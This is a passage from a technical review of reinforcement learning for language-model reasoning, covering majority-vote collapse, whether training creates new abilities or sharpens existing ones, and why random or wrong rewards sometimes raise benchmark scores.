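Predictions for individual networks were much less successful. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before majority-vote training and used them in simulations. In 71% of cases, the simulations correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The forecasts ranked runs well by risk but were poorly calibrated, with an average predicted chance of collapse of 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. In one network, where the theory predicted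 almost no growth of the shared shift, 17 of 42 runs still collapsed.

Part of the error arises because the theory treats the couplings as fixed, while training changes them. But the couplings changed little in the plain networks, so the theory must also be missing something else. Another experiment suggests that it leaves out other shared directions. Ding added a reward for using both answers equally often across the training set. With enough weight on this reward, the network no longer gave the same answer to every input, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on an arbitrary rule that divided the inputs about evenly.

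### When shared changes protect

Another kind of coupling delays collapse. An update that makes the model more confident on one question can also make it more confident on others, each in the direction it already leans. All questions then leave the unstable range sooner. If $\mu$ is the strength of this protective coupling, the critical number becomes

$$N_c=\frac{1}{\lambda^2G/\Lambda_c-\mu^2}$$

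where $G=\ln[F^*/F(a)]$ and $\Lambda_c\approx2.6$ is the value from the simulations. For $a=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this gives about 510 questions without protection, 950 at $\mu=0.03$ and 2,900 at $\mu=0.04$. Above $\mu=0.044$ the formula predicts no collapse at any size, and in simulations with $\mu$ at 0.05 or more, none occurred with up to 32,768 questions.

Protective coupling could also explain the transfer from wrongly answered problems. Training on a problem where the model favors a wrong answer strengthens that mistake, but it can also strengthen a right answer the model already favors on another problem. By itself, this coupling only strengthens existing preferences, so it cannot switch the model's preference from a wrong answer to a right one.

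### How correct labels could spread

An older theory of image classifiers shows how correct labels can outweigh wrong ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) starts with a classifier that labels many images, some of them wrongly. A new classifier learns from these labels and is penalized when a small change to an image changes the classifier's answer. Two images count as neighbors if small changes can turn both into the same image.

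The central assumption is expansion. For any sufficiently small set $V$ of images in class $i$, the set of its neighbors $\mathcal N(V)$ must be at least $c$ times as large, up to the whole class:

$$P_i(\mathcal N(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

Neighbors must also rarely belong to different classes. Let $m$ be the share of images that a small change could move into another class. If $c>3$ and fewer than a third of the labels in each class are wrong, the new classifier's error is at most

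$$\frac{2}{c-1}\times(\text{share of wrong labels})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,m$$

Suppose 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, $c=6$ and $m$ is negligible. If the new classifier reproduced wrong labels on 5% of the images, it would have to make the same mistake on their neighbors to stay consistent, and those neighbors make up at least 30% of the images. At most 10% of the images have wrong labels, so the classifier would contradict correct labels on at least 20% of the images to fit wrong ones on 5%. The classifier therefore fits the labels better overall if it doesn't reproduce the wrong ones, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 4%.

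Changing one digit in a mathematics problem usually changes the answer, so problems that share a method are better candidates for neighbors. A model that adds fractions by adding their tops and bottoms gets $1/2+1/3=2/5$, and the same rule gives $1/2+1/2=2/4$ instead of 1. If the model reliably votes for 1 on the second problem and uses one method for both, training on that vote also discourages the wrong rule on the first. Separation would then mean that problems the network treats alike need the same method. Simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the sixes violates this condition, because the shortcut is rewarded for giving the correct answer there but fails on most other fractions.

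Later work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels, suggests another link. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) requires expansion only between the wrongly and correctly labeled examples of each class. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces such expansion to overlap examples, which contain both a pattern the weak model can use and a harder one that the strong model can learn. In reasoning, an overlap example could be a problem that a model can solve by either trial and error or algebra. Trial and error makes most of the answers correct, so the majority vote also rewards the correct responses that use algebra. The model can then use algebra on problems too large for trial and error.

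Ding's equations show what such links could do if we relabel the two answers to each question as right and wrong instead of yes and no. The shared direction $v$ is then something like a sound method, which makes the right answer more likely on every question. Suppose the model leans toward the right answer on 80% of $N$ questions and the wrong one on the other 20%, with $a=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$. On a question where it leans toward the wrong answer, the ratio of the shared push toward the right answer to the question's own pull toward the wrong one is initially $0.6\,\lambda^2N$. With 100 questions this ratio is 0.6, so the wrong answer at first becomes more likely. With 1,000 it is 6, so the combined effect of the other questions begins to correct the mistake. More problems help if the shared direction favors right answers, and hurt if it favors the same answer to everything or if most of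 the majority votes are wrong.

This account does not explain the gain from the 32 problems whose majority answer was wrong, because they had almost no correct labels to spread. A more likely explanation is that the model became more decisive in general or formatted its answers more consistently.

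## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

After training, a model may solve a problem it used to get wrong either because it gained a new ability or because it became more likely to write a solution it could already produce. Researchers disagree about which of these usually happens in reinforcement learning, partly because they have different ways of deciding what a model could already produce.

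### Support and capability expansion

Let $p_\pi(x)$ be the probability that model $\pi$ solves problem $x$ in one attempt. A model's support is the set of responses to which it gives any probability above zero. Coverage measures how much probability the base model gives to correct responses, which here is $p_{\text{base}}(x)$. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define the capability boundary as the set of problems that a model can solve at least once with unlimited attempts:

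$$\mathcal B(\pi)=\{x:\lim_{k\to\infty}\text{pass@}k>0\}=\{x:p_\pi(x)>0\}$$

Training expands capability if $\mathcal B(\pi_{\text{RL}})$ contains a problem that $\mathcal B(\pi_{\text{base}})$ does not. It improves efficiency on a problem $x$ in both sets if $p_{\text{RL}}(x)>p_{\text{base}}(x)$.

Taken literally, these definitions make expansion almost impossible. A softmax gives every response some probability, so even a network with random weights "could already" solve every problem whose solution fits within its length limit. Many experiments drop the least likely tokens when sampling, which gives some responses zero probability, but the boundary then depends on a decoding setting.

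A useful definition therefore needs a budget. At a success rate of $p$, an even chance of at least one success takes about $0.69/p$ attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Chance of a success in 256 attempts | Chance of a success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | over 99.9% | 81% |
| 1% | 69 | 92% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001% | 693,147 | 0.03% | 0.002% |

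The last column is for a training group of the size used for R1-Zero. At a success rate of 0.1%, the algorithm samples a correct response about once in 63 visits to the problem.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses the term "effective support" for solutions common enough to find within a feasible sampling budget. By this standard, the same change can count as expansion or as efficiency, depending on the budget. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 10%. With 100 attempts, the chance of solving the problem rises from about 1% to nearly 100%, which looks like a new ability. With 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly have solved it too.

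### The base model barrier

Rare successes also make training require a lot of computation. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves this for a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. Each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens, and only that response earns a reward. The proof also assumes that some choice of last-layer weights, with their overall size fixed, scores each correct next token at least $\gamma$ higher than every alternative when the earlier tokens are correct.

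On prompts where the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$, a form of policy gradient raises that probability to $1-\varepsilon$ on average. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of reward checks it needs is

$$O\left(\frac{1/\alpha+1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

The cost of bringing the average error over all prompts below $\varepsilon$ depends on the hardest prompts. The likelihood quantile is the base model's probability of the correct response at the edge of the hardest share $\varepsilon$:

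$$Q(\varepsilon)=\sup\big\{\alpha:\Pr_x[\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)\le\alpha]\le\varepsilon\big\}$$

where $y^*(x)$ is now the correct response. In the bound, $1/Q(\varepsilon)$ takes the place of $1/\alpha$. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of writing the correct response on nine prompts out of ten, and a one-in-a-billion chance on the tenth. For a target error of 20%, $1/Q$ is 10. For a target of 5%, it is a billion.

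If the base model does no better than random guessing on the hardest prompts, the factor is $|V|^N$ for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, which grows exponentially with the length of the response. This is the base model barrier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that on some tasks no other algorithm that learns from outcome rewards can do much better. More pretraining does not always remove the barrier. On the hardest tasks, a base model trained on too few labelled examples to reach error $\varepsilon$ by itself can be as bad as random guessing on a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts.

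Rewarding individual steps avoids the need for exponentially many attempts. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits can take 10,000 tries to open, but at most 40 if each dial clicks at the right digit. Similarly, a checker that reports after every token whether the response is still correct reduces the worst-case factor from $|V|^N$ to $N|V|$. The base model then only has to give each correct next token a reasonable probability. If that probability is 0.5 for each of 100 tokens, the probability of the whole response is about $10^{-30}$, but finding each token takes about two tries.

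The experiment testing this used 32 kinds of prompt and responses of 128 tokens. On four kinds, the base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$. Training generated about 4.1 million responses, roughly 512,000 of them to these four kinds. At the starting probabilities, the chance of at least one correct response among those 512,000 was less than one in a million. Performance on the four kinds improved with step rewards but not with outcome rewards.

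The lower bounds describe worst cases, in which success on one prompt may not help with another. When questions share steps, as in the proofs about transformers, training on easy questions can help a model learn to solve hard ones that it almost never solves at first. The theorem also assumes a perfect step checker and a single correct response, but most mathematics problems have many acceptable solutions.

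### Base models with many attempts

The best-known evidence that training only improves reliability is from Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared pass@$k$ for base models and for versions trained with an answer key, including Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$.

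An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, so pass@1 is 2% and pass@256 is 99%. Training raises the success rate to 60% on 80 problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the other 20. Pass@1 is now 48%, but pass@256 has fallen to about 81%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores at large $k$, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with at least one sound chain of thought for 23. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and do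 not go beyond it.

But average scores can hide gains on individual problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after GRPO training, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%. Some of these differences may be due to chance. If each model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, there is a 25% chance that the trained model solves it within 64 attempts and the base model doesn't, and the same chance of the reverse.

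Base models do not always overtake trained models when both get many attempts. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of training. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The base model could already solve nearly all the problems within 256 attempts, so this benchmark left little room for new abilities to appear.

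### Curricula and tools

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find problems near the limit of what the model could solve. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then ran GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

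Pass@256 rose an average of 9.8 points above the base models across five models and three benchmarks, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. Of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while 38 problems that had been solvable became unsolvable.

The teacher's solutions supplied outside reasoning, so these gains do not show what a model can learn from its own reasoning alone. The average for ordinary GRPO also combines very different results. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. One of the five models was a specialized reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved no AIME 2024 problem on its first attempt. Some of the failures may therefore be due to length limits or answer formats rather than missing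 abilities.

Tools can let a model solve new problems because it can use each result to choose its next action. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model must first search for the director's name. Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions that required a search tool. They then tested the base and trained models on 100 questions with this two-step structure, allowing 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds per attempt. The base model solved 77 questions. The trained model solved 81, including five that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. On a single attempt, the base model did slightly better (36.3% against 33.5%), so the pattern is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found.

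Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded the capability boundary, but the outcome changed on only six questions, which is too few to establish this. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be gains 11% of the time. Their analysis also suggests that training mostly shifted probability among search strategies the base model already used. The comparison with imitation is clearer. A model fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same training questions solved only 73. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model could not, and failed on one that the fine-tuned model solved.

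### Combining known skills

Researchers have more control in experiments on combining skills, because they can choose what the model learns beforehand. Qu describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions, $f$ and $g$, but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them, and this ability transferred to new settings.

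Other experiments found that a model can know the parts of a task and still not learn to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve a chain of short algebra problems, carrying each result forward. After supervised training on two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on separate mathematical skills greatly improved those skills but rarely their combination, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. Transfer in the other direction is easier, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

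Qu's own experiment suggests an explanation for these differences. It uses two operations on five-digit strings. $F$ moves the first digit to the end, and $G$ adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 47102, $F$ gives 71024 and $G$ then gives 01024. Each problem requires two to four operations, including both kinds. Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then trained all of them with GRPO in the same way. Accuracy on a single attempt changed as follows:

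| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| $F$, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| $F$ and $G$ separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| $F$ and $G$, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |

In the third row, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly by itself, so mastering the individual operations does not predict which model improves. Mastery wasn't necessary either, since the models in the second row almost always failed when asked to perform $G$ alone but sometimes used it correctly within a combination. Whether the model ever wrote a complete correct solution during training was a better predictor.

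Gemma (third row) already had the ability to solve these problems before GRPO, in the literal sense, but a test with 64 attempts per problem did not detect it. It solved none of the 150 test problems, but it solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, which could mean as few as six correct responses in 128,000. At that rate, we would expect only 0.45 correct responses in the 9,600 attempts on the test problems, so finding none is no surprise. GRPO turned these rare successes into an average accuracy of 47.6%.

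Qu distinguishes three situations. If complete solutions are already common enough to find, training amplifies them. If the model has the skills but almost never combines them, it may need examples of combinations first. If it lacks the skills, it needs to learn them from other training. Qu has not yet shown that measuring the separate skills gives better predictions than looking at complete solutions alone.

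### Which tokens and internal features change

Another way to study the question is to look for the changes that produce the gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems. They let the base model write each response, except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. There they inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain:

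| How the response was written | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's top choice where the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice where they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and starting with that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Words associated with checking were less useful out of context. A rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" at certain points lowered accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model must have learned something about when to use such words, along with many other choices that are harder to notice.

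The hybrid responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per response. Many of these only change the wording. But suppose that ten choices are essential and the base model makes each correctly with probability 0.3. It would get all ten right about six times in a million, and would need about 117,000 attempts for an even chance of success. Modest changes to individual token probabilities can therefore make common a solution that the base model would almost never reach.

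With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model is within sampling error, but its lead over the trained model suggests that a trained model's own pass@256 can understate what it has learned. This may be because the trained model's responses are less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that the result does not show that training created reasoning paths unavailable to the base model.

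In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained one autoencoder on the base model and all later checkpoints together so that they could follow the same features throughout training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, formula markers and the boundaries between steps.

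Adding these features to the base model's activity raised its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. But strict accuracy also requires the answer to be in the right format. When the researchers accepted any format, accuracy changed only modestly, so the features mostly reproduced a formatting gain. Training for another 2,000 steps did more for reasoning, raising accuracy with any format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

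They also identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning but solved afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, which is good evidence that training made existing solutions more reliable on these problems. But failing one greedy attempt is a weak sign that a problem is out of reach, and these problems were not very hard for the base model, whose samples were right 23.5% of the time.

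Bangera and Gupta instead tested whether training improved the model's internal representation of mistakes. They planted errors in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. At all 13 checkpoints, the classifiers gave a flawed example a higher error score than a sound one about 80% to 84% of the time, with no clear trend. This is evidence that training did not improve this model's internal error detection, though the model's accuracy had risen by only 3.3 points.

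The effect also depends on the starting model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mainly sharpened behavior a Qwen model already had. The tasks were new to Llama and Gemma, and their reasoning became harder to follow than that of versions fine-tuned on examples.

### How sharpening and discovery can both be right

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that the training conditions determine which view is right. When responses are short, the set of problems is narrow and only the final answer is rewarded, a model can increase its reward most easily by repeating solutions that already work. Their earlier experiments and the base model barrier both fit this account. In the experiments, models trained with outcome rewards rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, while models also rewarded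 for progress within a solution solved many of them.

They expect discovery when a model learns to chain skills it already has, such as proposing a solution, checking it and revising it. This works best if the model is better at checking than at solving. Longer chains then succeed more often, so training reinforces them. The model may then write chains that the base model would almost never produce.

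A small calculation shows how much this can achieve. Suppose each try at a problem succeeds with probability $s$, and the model always recognizes success. After a failed try, it tries again with probability $c$ and otherwise gives a wrong answer. Its success rate per response is

$$P=\frac{s}{1-(1-s)\,c}$$

Suppose each try succeeds with probability $s=0.001$, and the model tries again after a failure with probability $c=0.2$. It then succeeds 0.12% of the time. If training raises $c$ to 0.98, it succeeds 4.8% of the time, even though each try is no more likely to succeed. The probability that the base model would continue after each of 20 failures is only about $10^{-14}$.

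Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether the models are compared per response or per try. The trained model makes about 48 tries per response and the base model 1.25, so the success rate per try is still 0.1%. With the same total number of tries, the base model would produce a correct solution about as often, but its tries would be spread over many responses, and someone with an answer key would have to pick out the correct one. The trained model finds and submits the solution itself. If it also learns from its failed tries, later ones can succeed more often, and its advantage no longer comes only from trying more.

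### Training without an answer key

The experiments above used an answer key or another outside check, so their results may not apply to label-free training. The two kinds of training differ most on problems the model rarely solves. Training with an answer key rewards the few correct responses, while training on a majority vote makes them less likely if a wrong answer is more common. Any improvement on such a problem must then come from training on other problems.

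A model can improve by training on problems other than the ones it is tested on. For example, Lee and colleagues' small transformer extended its addition to longer numbers. The evidence is weaker for difficult mathematics. Setlur and Kumar write that self-generated rewards have not shown promising results on the mathematics competitions AIME and HMMT. TTRL and RENT raised AIME scores, but they trained models on the test questions themselves.

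### A measurement that would separate the two views

The two views lead to different predictions about problems the base model almost never solves, so researchers would have to measure its success rate on them precisely before training. If 256 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If 100,000 attempts all fail, this limit falls to 0.003%. Qu also proposes giving the model the first few steps of a verified solution and measuring how often it can finish. If its success rate rises sharply, the model can carry out the later steps and mainly has trouble finding or combining the earlier ones.

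Researchers could then train the model on other problems and test it again, counting newly solved and newly failed problems separately. They would need to repeat the sampling to rule out changes due to chance, read the reasoning to exclude lucky guesses, and accept correct answers in any format. They should also give the model the same number of tokens before and after training, since trained models often write longer responses.

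If training only makes a model more reliable at reaching solutions it could already find, the gains should be limited to problems where it had a measurable success rate before training. It would be strong evidence of new abilities if the trained model reliably solved problems that the base model still failed after as many attempts as the whole training run had used, which is about 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

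## Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some language models get better at mathematics even when the reward has nothing to do with whether their answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH500 and improved with every reward:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
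|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The Llama and OLMo models in the same study mostly gained little from coin flips or wrong answers, or got worse.

A theory of this training has to explain both the gains in this model and their absence in others. Most of the accounts so far rely on a reward that favors right answers over wrong ones. A reward assigned by coin flip does not favor right answers (its Youden's index is zero), yet on this model it produced almost three quarters of the gain produced by rewards based on the true answers.

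### Why random rewards should do nothing

If the reward is random, the advantage $A$ is independent of the response, so the average update splits into two factors, and the second is zero because probabilities add up to one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

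GRPO makes the first factor zero too, by subtracting the group's mean reward. Even if most of the rewarded responses are right, the rewards don't push the model toward right answers on average, because most of the penalized responses are then right as well.

The model can change even when the average update is zero, because the random steps of a single run rarely cancel exactly. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points even when each response had only a 0.1% chance of a reward. At that rate, a group of 16 responses contained a rewarded one only 1.6% of the time, so about one of the 64 questions in each batch had any effect. Either some part of the algorithm pushes the random updates in a consistent direction, or the model starts in a state from which random changes tend to help.

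### Clipping as a hidden signal

The calculation above ignores clipping, which has no effect on the first update after sampling. Shao and colleagues made eight updates with each batch of responses, so clipping could act on the later ones. They set the limit at 20%, so a token gets no further push once its probability has moved more than that in the intended direction. Take a common token and a rare one, with advantages of +1 and −1 equally likely:

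| Probability when sampled | Probability now | Push if $A=+1$ | Push if $A=-1$ | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

Clipping could lower the common token's probability only if that probability rose above 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can only raise it. For the rare token, clipping counters changes in either direction. Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. In their runs, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

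One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although nothing runs the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half of the gain.

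An experiment without any training supports this account. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points, while the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Strengthening a habit helps only if the habit works for that model. But code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues denied rewards to responses containing Python, the format reward no longer improved accuracy, but rewarding wrong answers still improved it on MATH500.

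In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation for the gains from random rewards, but their ablation is less conclusive. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though some runs still reached high accuracy. Two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could by itself explain why those runs changed so little.

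Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. When they trained the same model with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio does not rule out the clipping explanation, because the unclipped part is random and averages to zero. Its total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from a constant bias grows in proportion to the number. A bias one seventeenth the size of the random part would catch up after about 290 updates, and a run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400.

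Their training runs are stronger evidence, because accuracy often improved with clipping turned off and sometimes fell with it on. Clipping may contribute to some gains, but it is not necessary for them.

### Test problems seen in pretraining

Random changes could also help a model recall answers it has already seen. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word for 54.6% of MATH500 problems and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model reproduced the missing text of any problem in a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen model.

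Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. Each problem combined random numbers in 5 or 10 steps, and a close answer earned part of the reward. True rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding inaccuracy quickly ruined performance.

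This fits contamination, but the new problems also differ from MATH500 in other ways. They involve long decimal calculations instead of varied mathematics, so a habit that helps on MATH500 might not help on them. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison because its questions are ordinary competition problems written after the models' training cutoff. On AIME 2025, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for true rewards, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3.

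In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the recalled answers inside the network. During training on wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the correct MATH500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. The researchers then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this circuit raised or lowered accuracy on the contaminated problems.

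These interventions show that the circuit affects the answers, but not that the answers were memorized. Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which would also include any problem the model had learned to solve. The Minerva results are hard to reconcile with their interpretation, because scores changed about as much as on MATH500, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of Minerva problems in Wu and colleagues' test. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found that true, wrong and random rewards all produced a small gain on the same questions, which they attribute to better formatting.

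### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain may come from the way researchers measured the starting model. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models were much less accurate when prompted with Qwen's official chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template.

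Graphcore Research's summary of the *Spurious Rewards* paper notes that critics put the model's accuracy on MATH500 before reinforcement learning at 64.3%, not 49.4%. With that baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5 percentage points, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no additional training.

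The model is sensitive to even meaningless changes in the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that one irrelevant prompt raised its MATH500 score by 19.4 points without training, only two points less than training with random rewards did. If the model starts out so poorly set up for the test, many different changes could improve its score.

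### Entropy and model strength

Some researchers attribute the gains to lower entropy, meaning that the model concentrates probability on fewer responses. Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases, so lower entropy can't be the general cause.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less harm to strong models. Suppose $n$ of $G$ responses are right. With true rewards, the amounts by which the right responses beat the group average add up to $n(G-n)/G$. Chen and colleagues define damage as the part of this total that is lost when rewards are random. On average the whole total is lost, so for 16 responses the average damage is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if fourteen are right.

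But the loss is also 1.75 if only two answers are right, and it always equals the entire amount that true rewards would have given. A strong model loses less because true rewards would have given it less. This helps to explain why its accuracy fluctuates less during training, but not why random rewards would raise that accuracy.

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable. The effect is therefore not limited to Qwen models. Within the Qwen family, the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less than its larger version. Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination can't explain the effect, but the Llama result doesn't rule it out, because they report signs that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 had seen MATH500.

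### Gains on newly generated problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided contamination by generating arithmetic word problems. They trained successive checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B's pretraining for 500 steps each. The last checkpoint from the main stage of pretraining started at 2.5% accuracy. True rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. The next checkpoint, which had trained on another 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text, started at 13.5%. Random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, and four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

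So random rewards can improve a model's performance on problems it has never seen, but the effect is erratic. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether better responses explain the difference between the two versions. They trained both on the same saved responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses. On the earlier version's responses, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier version gained 0.6. On the later version's responses, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points. Accidentally rewarding more right answers can't explain the later version's larger gains, since both versions learned from identical data. However, the 4.5-point average comes mostly from one run that reached 80.0%, and the other 15 runs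 gained an average of only about 0.4 points.

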